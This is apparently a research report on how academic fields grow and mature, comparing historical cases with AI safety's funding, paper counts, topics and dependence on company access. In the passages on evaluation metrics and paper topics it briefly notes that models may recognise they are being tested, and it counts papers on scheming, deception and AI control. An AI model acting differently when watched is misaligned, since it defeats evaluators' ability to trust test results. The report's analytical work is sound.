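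Both generations of firms had the same broad purpose and belonged to the same movement, so purpose can't explain the difference between them. The change of funder may explain part of it, but the later firms also drew on Horowitz's advice to organise by issue instead of by region and to develop their own moral case.

Neoliberals, who wanted to revive free-market ideas against central planning, had a long-term plan from early on. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938, and after the war interrupted their efforts, the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947. He persuaded funders to support sympathetic academics and writers for decades instead of seeking quick political wins. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant Keynesian economics in the 1970s, neoliberals had an alternative ready.

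Muehlhauser thinks they may have succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could pay to spread the ideas. If so, a field that copied Hayek's plan without such backers would probably grow more slowly.

### Growth without a plan, and plans without growth

American environmentalism grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s without a small group of funders directing it. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the national problems deserving more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations had 40 by 1975.

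Muehlhauser calls this growth relatively organic, though foundations gave early money to almost every environmental organisation founded in those years. But they had little to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day in 1970, and members and small donors came to provide most of the support for the largest organisations.

Some of the environmental movement's biggest gains were accidental. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 included a vague requirement that federal agencies report on the environmental impact of major projects. The large environmental organisations had played almost no part in passing it and did not at first see its importance. Then they realised they could sue over missing or poor reports. The courts interpreted the requirement broadly, and these lawsuits became one of the organisations' main tools.

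Environmentalism also counts against the idea that a field needs rich beneficiaries. Its demands often cost companies money, and some of them, such as preserving wilderness, bring hardly any material benefit to anyone with political power. Animal advocacy has been similar in this respect and has also relied mostly on small donations. But it declined in the first half of the twentieth century, so popular funding doesn't guarantee steady growth either.

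Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had determined founders and some philanthropic money but hardly grew. Cryonics companies freeze people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and they had preserved only about 250 people in the half-century after the field began in the 1960s. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. When the US government created a large nanotechnology programme, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science.

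Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser adds another possible reason, though he is very uncertain about it. Advocates of both went to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of cryobiologists and chemists, the scientists in the closest fields, who responded by keeping them out. According to a cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists amended their society's bylaws to block cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

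These two cases are important because they are the study's only unsuccessful attempts to build an academic field deliberately. They show that founders, donors and decades of effort are not enough to guarantee success.

### Did Rockefeller money make molecular biology?

Molecular biology is a favourite example of what a funder can do. The Rockefeller Foundation hired the mathematician Warren Weaver in 1932 to run its natural sciences division. From 1933 to 1951 his programme paid scientists to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living things. Weaver used the name "molecular biology" in 1938, fifteen years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

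Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing molecular biology "almost singlehandedly". The Rockefeller Foundation says Weaver's work successfully launched a new field, and a forum post, *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, recommends an essay on how Weaver "basically created" it. The historian Lily Kay argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that the field did not develop at random.

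Another historian, Pnina Abir-Am, attacked the standard account in 1982. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (Vivette García Deister, 2011) sets out Abir-Am's argument. She accepted that the Rockefeller Foundation had hastened the use of physical techniques in biology. The foundation was also one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was changing, between 1930 and 1960. But she denied that this made it important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. The historians Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each published a reply.

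Robert Kohler had already argued in *The Management of Science* (1976) that Weaver's policies deeply influenced several existing disciplines, especially biochemistry, and that Weaver invented the role of a manager who oversees science from inside a foundation. This is compatible with much of what Abir-Am says, because a funder can change how biochemists work without founding the discipline that some of them later join.

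Kohler's archival evidence also shows that Weaver chose to fund areas with some success behind them and obvious promise ahead. Biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology qualified because they already had clear problems, good facilities and a supply of recruits. Biophysics did not qualify, and Weaver wrote in 1938 that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they had little chance of a permanent job. Building up the field would have required endowing professorships, constructing laboratories and training people, which the foundation was unwilling to do.

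Weaver chose fields he expected to flourish, so the success of the fields Rockefeller supported may not be due entirely to its funding. The same problem affects every history of a successful grant programme. In a 1936 progress report, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the support had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature or quality, though he thought some of the work would not have happened otherwise.

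Much else helped molecular biology grow. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, points to the scientists who fled Nazi Germany and other fascist countries, several of whom became founders of the field. The Rockefeller Foundation helped many refugees settle, but it had not caused them to leave. New instruments such as the electron microscope and the ultracentrifuge let researchers study large molecules. From about 1960, European governments founded institutes of molecular biology.

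Greslehner (2023), in *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, concludes that molecular biology had many origins and was not a planned merger of older disciplines. One origin was physicists moving into biology after the Second World War. Some were shocked by the atomic bomb, and many credited the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* with drawing them in.

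The field's funders also changed. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history from the science-policy centre CSPO, says private foundations paid for most American academic research in biology before the war. Federal money replaced theirs afterwards, and in 1951 Weaver presented a plan to move Rockefeller's funds elsewhere. The Rockefeller Archive Center likewise describes government and industry taking over on a larger scale by the 1950s. The foundation was therefore an important early patron, but it did not build the field alone or fund it in its years of greatest growth.

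### Testing purpose and money

The table places the nine cases on both features. The entries for growth are rough, because the histories seldom give headcounts.

| Field | Built on purpose? | Who paid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Yes | A few foundations and a federal agency | Fast |
| Geriatrics after 1980 | Yes, from an existing specialty | One large foundation and the government | Substantial, rate unclear |
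| Law and economics | Yes | A few foundations | Fast |
| Neoliberalism | Yes | Businesses and wealthy donors | Slow, then fast in the 1970s |
| Animal advocacy | Yes | Mostly small donors | Uneven |
| Cryonics | Yes | Mostly a few donors | Very slow |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes | Mostly a few donors | Very slow |
| Molecular biology | Partly | One large foundation, then governments | Fast after the war |
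| Environmentalism | Partly | Mostly small donors, with early foundation grants | Fast |

Building a field on purpose passes the test of having a mechanism, at least for headcount. Weaver's young physicists stayed out of biophysics because it had no jobs, and a funder who endows professorships removes that obstacle. Manne's fellowship shows how a grant can produce researchers, even if some of the 16 fellows who became academics would have done so anyway. The mechanism is weaker for maturity, because a fellowship can give someone time to look for a method that works but can't ensure that one exists.

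The evidence is much weaker. Seven of the nine fields had deliberate builders, and their growth ranged from fast to almost none. The two that were only partly deliberate both grew fast. But Muehlhauser was looking for attempts at field-building and had little reason to collect fields that nobody tried to build, so his sample doesn't show that planning is useless. Until someone assembles a group of unplanned fields that includes failures, purpose doesn't pass the evidence test.

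A forecaster can usually judge purpose in advance, since a foundation that starts a fellowship tends to announce it. But hindsight can mislead, as it does with molecular biology. Weaver first called his programme "vital essences" and then "experimental biology", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and Kohler says that his aim was not to develop disciplines as such. Someone who classified fields in 1935 could not have recorded a plan to build molecular biology, because people could describe the programme that way only after the field had succeeded. A forecaster should therefore go by what funders said they were doing at the time.

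Who funded a field is easier to judge in advance than whether it was built on purpose, because grants leave records. The source of funding could also plausibly affect a field's growth, but in either direction. A single large funder can act fast and wait decades for results, as Olin did, but the field would lose much of its money if that funder left. Many small donors are harder to organise but less likely to leave all at once. Businesses will fund a field generously when it helps them and may stop when it doesn't, as the early conservative law firms discovered.

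The fast fields may differ from the slow ones in whether someone else began to pay after the first funders. The number of funders doesn't separate them, since a few donors paid for law and economics, which flourished, and a few also sustained cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. American medical schools made ethics compulsory and so needed people to teach it, law schools competed to have economics programmes, and governments took over the funding of molecular biology. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology never found a comparable second source of support.

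This pattern deserves some suspicion because it comes from searching the same nine cases until something fit. Growth also helps a field find a second payer, so finding one can't explain the field's earlier growth. The pattern could still help a forecaster who checks whether the new money has arrived by the date of the forecast.

### Where AI safety stands

In 2019, almost all of AI safety looked like a small field that a few people had built on purpose. This was much less true by 2026. At the three big machine-learning conferences, dedicated organisations or funders backed five of the nine safety papers in 2019. In 2026, they backed 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the counting team could retrieve.

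| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a dedicated organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30-fold |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 201-fold |
| Dedicated share | 56% | 16% | |

The 2019 share rests on so few papers that one more or one fewer would move it by 11 points. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to between 17% and 18%. But the team's list of organisations includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, which both do a great deal of AI research unrelated to safety. The share from organisations that exist mainly for AI safety must therefore be smaller.

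The subjects of the outside papers give some reason to doubt that they are part of the same field. About 81% of all the safety papers in the count, which covers 2019 to 2026, are about interpretability, alignment training, safeguards, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or adversarial robustness (making a model hard to fool). A company that only wanted a reliable product would have reasons to work on all five.

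Researchers would have little reason to study some other subjects unless they worried about dangerous AI. These include scheming and deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, AI control, biological risk and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. These subjects account for 106 papers, or under 5%. The published totals by subject don't separate dedicated groups from outsiders, so we can't assume that outsiders wrote only the commercially useful papers.

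People in other fields, however, don't have to share the founders' motives. Conservative foundations paid to build law and economics, but Muehlhauser notes that many of its scholars lean left or simply want to make the study of law more empirical. Nobody leaves them out when measuring the field's success. By the same standard, a paper that makes models easier to interpret belongs to AI safety whatever its author's reasons. But its author may not intend to work on catastrophic risk next year, and so should not count as a lasting addition to the field's headcount.

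Whether AI safety is still comparable to fields that relied on a few dedicated groups therefore depends on what is being forecast. The comparison no longer fits its published output, because outsiders account for 800 of the 945 papers added between the 2019 and 2026 figures. It still fits the headcount from McAleese's list, because that list covers mainly dedicated organisations.

Much of the rise in outside papers probably had an external cause. Safety's share of conference papers jumped most between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT had made the behaviour of language models a central subject across machine learning. AI safety's founders did not plan that, just as Hayek did not plan the inflation of the 1970s. But they may have prepared for it, as the neoliberals and bioethicists did, by having problems and methods ready for newcomers.

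Citations could help settle how much credit the builders deserve. If outside papers mostly use methods that dedicated groups invented, then the early fellowships and grants had a much larger effect than the 16% share suggests. If outsiders mostly cite each other and ordinary machine-learning research, they would probably have written similar papers anyway. The counting team lists citation analysis as possible future work.

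One comparison from 2016, with cryonics, now looks less apt. Cryobiologists tried to exclude cryonicists from their societies, whereas the leading machine-learning conferences have accepted a growing number of safety papers. AI safety shared some early traits with cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, including a small circle of futurists and a popular book that came before most of the experiments. A forecaster who considered only those traits would have expected AI safety to stay small.

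### Who pays for AI safety?

AI safety's philanthropic funding is highly concentrated. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of the safety papers published from 2019 to 2026. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Open Philanthropy received 87% of the credits that went to these three. This looks like the concentration in law and economics under Olin, or in geriatrics if government funding is excluded.

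However, 120 papers are only about 5% of the roughly 2,300 whose full text the team could read, and a fifth of the 600 or so linked to any dedicated organisation or funder. AI safety has one dominant philanthropist, but most of its conference papers don't mention any philanthropist from the list. Universities, governments and companies presumably paid for most of the papers, though the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

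Acknowledgments also understate how much work one funder supports. A funder may pay for a training programme whose fellows thank the programme but not the funder. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led the work on 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. A count of acknowledgments gives a small travel grant the same weight as three years of salary, and it leaves out policy work, training and anything else that doesn't lead to a conference paper.

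So AI safety only partly passes the last of the four tests, which is whether it clearly has the feature. One donor clearly dominates the philanthropic funding, but it is unclear what share of all spending is philanthropic. Anyone who wants to match AI safety with past fields by their main source of money therefore has to guess what AI safety's main source is.

The difference matters most if Open Philanthropy changes its priorities, as the Rockefeller Foundation did in 1951. Losing every paper that credits Open Philanthropy would have cut the conference total by about 5% and the dedicated groups' total by about 20%. Non-profits would probably suffer more than either figure suggests, because they have no income from student fees or products. Molecular biology kept growing after Rockefeller left because governments were already funding it. AI safety research at universities and companies now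 has other funders too, but a forecast of continued growth for the non-profits that make up much of McAleese's headcount still depends heavily on one funder's plans.

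## Does it matter whether researchers agree on methods?

Money and jobs bring people into a field, but they don't ensure that researchers can build on each other's results. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives the best-known account of how a field reaches that point. Kuhn argued that before a science has a paradigm, rival schools pick different problems and can't agree on what would count as a solution. For example, in the 1770s Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each came across oxygen, probably independently, and understood it in incompatible ways. Lavoisier's measurements then showed that burning is a reaction with oxygen, and chemists could apply the same idea to breathing and much else. Kuhn called the work that follows such a success normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until too many results don't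 fit it.

People in AI safety often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no shared framework yet. The label is hard to check because Kuhn used "paradigm" for both a set of ideas and a set of techniques, as he later admitted. Critics also doubted that everyone in a mature science shares one framework.

In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), the sociologist Richard Whitley proposed two features that are easier to measure. Task uncertainty is how unsure researchers are about which problems matter and whether their techniques give reliable results. Mutual dependence is how much they need each other's results and approval to make a reputation. Physicists after the Second World War had low uncertainty and high dependence. Management researchers had high uncertainty and low dependence, and could publish for years without using a colleague's findings. Both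 features come in degrees, so a field can move towards agreement without a revolution. Its members can also agree on techniques while still arguing about which problems matter.

### Measuring agreement

If shared ideas make it easier to work together, agreement should show up in who writes papers with whom. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, tested this on eight fields by linking any two authors who had published together. A young field consists of small, separate groups of coauthors. In seven of the eight, the groups eventually joined into one cluster that contained most of the authors.

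A longer account, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, gives the rule that links followed as fields grew:

links = A × (authors)^α

A and α are constants for each field. If α is 1, the average author has the same number of collaborators as the field grows. If α is above 1, each doubling of the field multiplies links per author by 2^(α−1), the factor shown in the last column below.

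| Field | Authors | α | Change in links per author when the field doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

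Cold fusion, the supposed fusion of atoms at room temperature, attracted 871 publications but never produced a solid experiment or a connected community. Quantum computing looked similar until 1994 or 1995, growing slightly without its researchers becoming more closely connected. New algorithms then gave them something in common.

One failed field is a small sample, and the pattern has another explanation. Young scientists now move between universities every few years as postdocs, and Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that this movement connects distant groups. This could happen whether or not the groups agree. Large collections of unrelated research, such as all American patents, can show the same transition, so Bettencourt and Kaiser think the transition is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient.

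Fields don't become connected at any particular size either. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), a follow-up on nine fields, found that H5N1 research became connected at 18 authors, string theory at 915 and sustainability science at 6,285. The co-authorship map in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* includes 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety. That is more than any of the nine fields needed, but the thresholds vary so widely that it is little evidence that AI safety has become connected.

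Researchers can also share ideas without ever working together, in which case their reference lists should show it. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, linked two older papers whenever a newer one cited both. They then measured how sharply the older papers divide into camps, using a quantity called modularity:

Q = (share of links inside camps) − (share expected by chance)

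With two equal camps, half the links would fall inside camps by chance. If nobody cites the other camp, Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a quarter of the links run between camps, Q is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Modularity fell in all three areas studied. In string theory, it dropped in the mid-1980s, after Michael Green and John Schwarz had removed a mathematical inconsistency from the theory. In higher-order network science, which studies interactions among three or more things at once, modularity was 0.82 before 2020 and 0.55 afterwards. When the researchers excluded one review article, only about a fifth of the fall around 2020 remained. In graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, modularity fell from 2017 to 2021 and then rose again, perhaps because the field had begun to divide into specialties.

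Nakajima and colleagues chose areas they already knew had come together, so their study can't show how often that happens. They mention that computational social science became more fragmented between 2000 and 2020. Nobody appears to have run the same test on AI safety.

### Do fields need 30 to 40 years?

A much-discussed complaint within AI safety is that its leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Each follows a different idea about how to solve the problem, so adding another researcher does little to speed up the others. A commenter in an online discussion of this complaint argued that demanding fields generally mature slowly because their founders' ideas are so attractive that young researchers adopt them and merely add details. On this account, serious criticism and common ground between the founders arrive only with a younger generation 20 to 30 years later. The commenter concluded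 that such fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to reach normal science, and could think of no case in which anyone had sped this up.

The commenter took alignment to be 10 to 15 years old and concluded that it had at least another 25 to 35 years to go, but subtracting those ages from 30 to 40 years gives 15 to 30. The predicted date also depends on the starting point. The rule puts maturity between 2030 and 2040 if we count from the Singularity Institute's founding in 2000, and between 2044 and 2054 if we count from 2014.

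Some older fields fit the rule. Neoliberal ideas took from 1947 until the 1970s to gain influence, and law and economics took about 40 years to spread from Chicago to most elite law schools. But the network studies include several fields whose researchers found common ground sooner.

| Field | Records begin | Turning point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | 1974 | 1984, the "first string revolution" | 10 years |
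| Graph representation learning | 2005 | 2017–2021, citations converge | 12–16 years |
| Higher-order network science | 2000 | 2020, citations converge | 20 years |
| Scrapie and prions | 1960 | 1982, the prion theory | 22 years |
| Quantum computing | 1967 | about 1995, quantum algorithms | 28 years |

These gaps are rough because the records start only where the database search does, and some of the research is older. String theory goes back to the late 1960s, which would make its gap about 15 years. Reaching a turning point also falls short of maturity as defined here. String theorists agreed on a framework in the 1980s, but physicists still have no experiment that confirms it. Bioethics is a better counterexample because most American medical schools had made it compulsory within about two decades.

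The rule's mechanism is doubtful too. Schwarz was one of string theory's early researchers, so the field's breakthrough did not have to wait for a new generation. In AI safety, the founders' ideas lost their central place within about a decade. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, tracks the rise and decline of the field's research directions. One of the oldest is agent foundations, the attempt to describe an ideal agent mathematically before anyone builds one. It began in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The dataset lists few agent foundations events after 2021, and in 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy.

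Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. The first figure covers only nine events, but the share has clearly fallen. Newcomers had less reason to adopt the founders' ideas because large language models gave them something new to study, and because most people who write safety papers now come from outside the dedicated groups.

But a field can lose interest in its founders' ideas without agreeing on methods. The dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year, and many were small groups with a narrow specialty. The commenter may have been wrong about why agreement takes so long but still be right that AI safety will take decades to reach it.

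### Do more researchers bring maturity sooner?

If research work stacked perfectly, four times as many researchers would finish the job in a quarter of the time. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show why this is unlikely even when everyone works on the same problem. In the model, each researcher has a level of knowledge. At random moments, on average once per unit of time, a researcher either takes one step forward or catches up by copying a colleague who knows more.

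In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is ahead, and only the leaders try anything new. A community of N researchers then advances at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

steps per unit of time. That is about 8 steps for 100 researchers and 16 for 400, so four times as many people finish in half the time. The faster the leaders move, the more of their time everyone else spends catching up.

In the least favourable version, nobody knows who is ahead, and people learn from colleagues picked at random. Progress then has a maximum speed, however many people join. If researchers spend half their time on new work, a pair advances at 0.72 steps per unit of time, and the maximum for a community of any size is 1.36. A large field therefore gains much more from its size when its members can tell whose results are worth building on.

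The model is abstract, but Nunn and colleagues note that it agrees with an empirical study by Chu and Evans (2021), which found slower progress per researcher in larger fields, even among equally mature ones. A larger field can still make faster progress overall, as it does in the favourable version of the model. But the finding suggests that a tenfold rise in safety papers will increase understanding by much less than tenfold.

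The model has only one path to follow, so it also leaves out a benefit of disagreement. Critics of the stacking complaint replied that most ideas for alignment will probably fail, so it is useful for people to try different ones. Suppose each idea has an independent 5% chance of working and takes 30 years to develop. Ten such ideas give a 40% chance that at least one works, and fifty give 92%, but the answer still takes 30 years. Adding researchers therefore improves the chance of success much more than it speeds up the answer, unless they can also shorten the work on each idea.

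Some researchers prefer to measure progress by effort rather than calendar time. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares problems by the person-years they took. It places AI safety above the steam engine in difficulty but probably below the Apollo programme, and its guess is that 10% to 20% of the work is done. If effort has grown and will keep growing by 21% a year, McAleese's figure for technical staff, and every person-year counts equally, the rest would take 8 to 12 years. If speed rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, it would take 17 to 24 years. These figures depend on that initial guess, but they show that the disagreement over how researchers' efforts add up can roughly double a forecast.

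### What safety papers are about

Two counts of conference papers show which problems AI safety researchers have chosen. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts papers at three machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers those three and seven more, including conferences on language and on AI ethics.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
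|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| AI control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The two counts aren't fully independent, because they cover some of the same conferences and both used DeepSeek language models to sort the papers. The share of papers on adversarial robustness still differs between them by a factor of two, which suggests that the topics aren't clearly separated.

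Neither count shows a field that has settled on one problem. The largest topic has at most about a third of the papers, and in the three-conference count it changed from adversarial robustness to interpretability in 2023. Working on the same topic is also a weaker form of agreement than using the same method, since two people can both work on interpretability and disagree about what would count as understanding a model.

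Researchers agree more on how to score results. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. This habit comes largely from machine learning as a whole, since 69% of the AI ethics papers in the same count also use them. In Whitley's terms, relying on automated metrics makes a technique look more certain than it is if the scores don't predict how a model behaves in real use, which can happen when models recognise that they are being tested.

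Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the closest thing AI safety has to Kuhn's model solution. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, papers about RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and it stopped being a safety topic because it had become standard practice in machine learning. Measuring agreement only among safety researchers would miss this success. They could keep producing methods that others adopt and still look divided, because they move on to unsolved problems.

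John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that the field settled on problems where people can make progress instead of the ones that matter most. The small number of papers on agent foundations fits this argument. So does a finding by Silva, whose own criticism of the field is that it ignores harm to Black communities. She found that AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%.

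Conference papers exaggerate this pattern, since researchers publish much of their work on control and scheming elsewhere. Researchers also have reason to choose tractable problems. They could not study how a capable language model deceives people until such models existed, and methods that work on today's models may be the best available starting point for work on future ones. *How hard a problem is alignment?* takes a hopeful view, and rates the danger lower than it would have five years earlier, partly because of progress in aligning language models.

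The disagreement is mainly about whether today's methods will keep working on much more capable systems, and counting papers or mapping networks can't settle that. Physicists who wrongly treated heat as a fluid also shared a framework, and their reference lists would probably have looked well integrated. If Wentworth is right, AI safety could pass every test of consolidation and still be no closer to solving its central problem.

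### Could AI safety do without a paradigm?

Safety engineers make aircraft and chemical plants less dangerous without a unifying theory of their own. They borrow from physics, statistics and psychology, and the problem of preventing accidents holds their field together. If AI safety is a field of this kind, it would be a mistake to wait for someone to give it a founding theory, as Lavoisier did for chemistry.

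*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) organises the field's work in much this way. It begins with assessing risk and then covers building trustworthy systems, which it divides into defining a system's purpose, designing and building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Researchers could make progress on each step even if they disagree about how intelligence works.

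Past fields organised around a problem came together at very different sizes. Sustainability science had 6,285 authors before most of them belonged to one network, by far the most of the nine fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser compared. H5N1 research, which grew because people feared a pandemic, reached that point with the fewest. Both brought together people from different specialties, but flu researchers could draw on methods that already worked for other strains. Having proven methods to borrow may matter more than whether a field starts from a problem or a theory.

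Safety engineers agree on how to check each other's work, even if they share no grand theory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares their habits with those of alignment researchers. In a pilot, none of the alignment papers had results confirmed by anyone outside the original team. None of the papers on RLHF or mechanistic interpretability tested the worst case. The pilot is too small to describe the whole field, and a larger study is under way.

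For forecasting a field's maturity, whether researchers agree on how to check results is more useful than whether they share a paradigm. Agreement on checking could plausibly help a field mature, because a regulator can rely on a result that an independent group has confirmed without taking sides in a dispute about theory. A forecaster can also observe it at the time, by looking at whether groups repeat each other's tests, whereas historians usually recognise a paradigm only after it has succeeded. However, nobody has yet compared how fast fields matured with and without independent checking. Neither kind of agreement seems necessary for a field to attract many researchers, since cold fusion drew in more than 1,600 authors without either.

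## Does it matter that outsiders depend on companies for access?

Independent groups can confirm a result only if they can study the same thing. A chemist who doubted Lavoisier could burn something and weigh what was left, but someone who doubts a company's report on its newest AI model may need that company's permission to study the model.

Access to a model can mean several things, and a researcher may have some of them without the others.

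| Kind of access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Sending it questions and reading the answers | Anyone with an account, once the company releases it |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Studying and altering its internal workings, and repeating a test on an unchanged model | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise mostly staff |
| Training data and records | Tracing where a behaviour came from | Mostly staff |
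| Internal tests and monitoring | Checking whether the company's safeguards work | Mostly staff |
| Computing power | Training large models and running big experiments | Anyone who can pay |

Dependence on companies could slow a field down by limiting how many people can work on its hardest questions. It could also make the findings less trustworthy, because a researcher who needs a company's permission has a reason not to annoy it. Either effect can occur without the other. A company could give hundreds of researchers access and censor them all, or give access to only three and let them publish everything.

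### Computer security

Computer security researchers rarely needed permission to start work. They could buy a program or a router and look for ways to break in. A maker that refused to help still couldn't take the product back.

Some companies tried to stop outsiders from publishing. In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to break its copy-protection schemes, and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues did so. When they planned to present the work in April 2001, the group warned that they might face legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against getting round copy protection. The researchers withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it that August. In 2005 Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn after he showed an audience in Las Vegas how to attack its routers.

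These threats delayed some papers and probably scared some people away from certain subjects, but the field grew anyway. About 100 people came to the first DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in 1993, and about 30,000 came in 2019, which is growth of roughly 25% a year. Many attendees are hobbyists, so this isn't a headcount of researchers, but growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal threats kept the field small.

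Publication also put pressure on companies. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that software makers became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix for a flaw at any given moment once the flaw was public. The American government later gave security researchers more protection. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress approved an exemption from the 1998 law for good-faith security research, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge such researchers under the main anti-hacking statute.

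Computer security became a closer comparison with AI when software moved from people's desks to companies' servers. Outsiders can't get their own copy of a bank's website to attack at home, and breaking into the live one without permission is a crime. Many companies therefore began to give permission through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Netscape started one in 1995 and Google in 2010. When the US Defense Department ran one in 2016, about 1,400 people registered and found 138 valid flaws in under a month. So a field can attract plenty of people even when they need permission. However, the company running a bounty decides which systems participants may attack, and often whether they may publish what they find.

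### Drug safety

A drug company usually runs and pays for the trials of its own product, so outsiders start in a worse position than someone who can test a router at home. Regulators solved part of this problem by requiring companies to provide trial evidence before they can sell a drug.

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof from controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA had outside experts review products it had approved between 1938 and 1962. Based on their review, it classified more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products as ineffective.

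But other people did not automatically get the regulator's access. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA had 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result, and only 3 appeared as the FDA saw them. A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51, or 94%, seemed positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

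This gap narrowed only after other rules came in. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and the number of trials on the main American registry rose by 73% in about five months. In 2007 a US law required companies to post the results of many trials, 69 years after the FDA gained the right to see evidence of safety.

The law's effect on growth is less clear. It presumably created jobs in the field, because companies had to hire statisticians and doctors to run controlled trials, but it also made trials more expensive. Drug companies remained deeply involved in the research, but they could not sell a drug if they withheld the research from the regulator.

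### Research on smoking

Researchers didn't need a tobacco company's permission to study smoking, because cigarettes were on sale everywhere and hospitals had plenty of smokers. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper in 1939 linking smoking to lung cancer, and that an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950.

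In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. They used the funding partly to support sceptics and create controversy among scientists.

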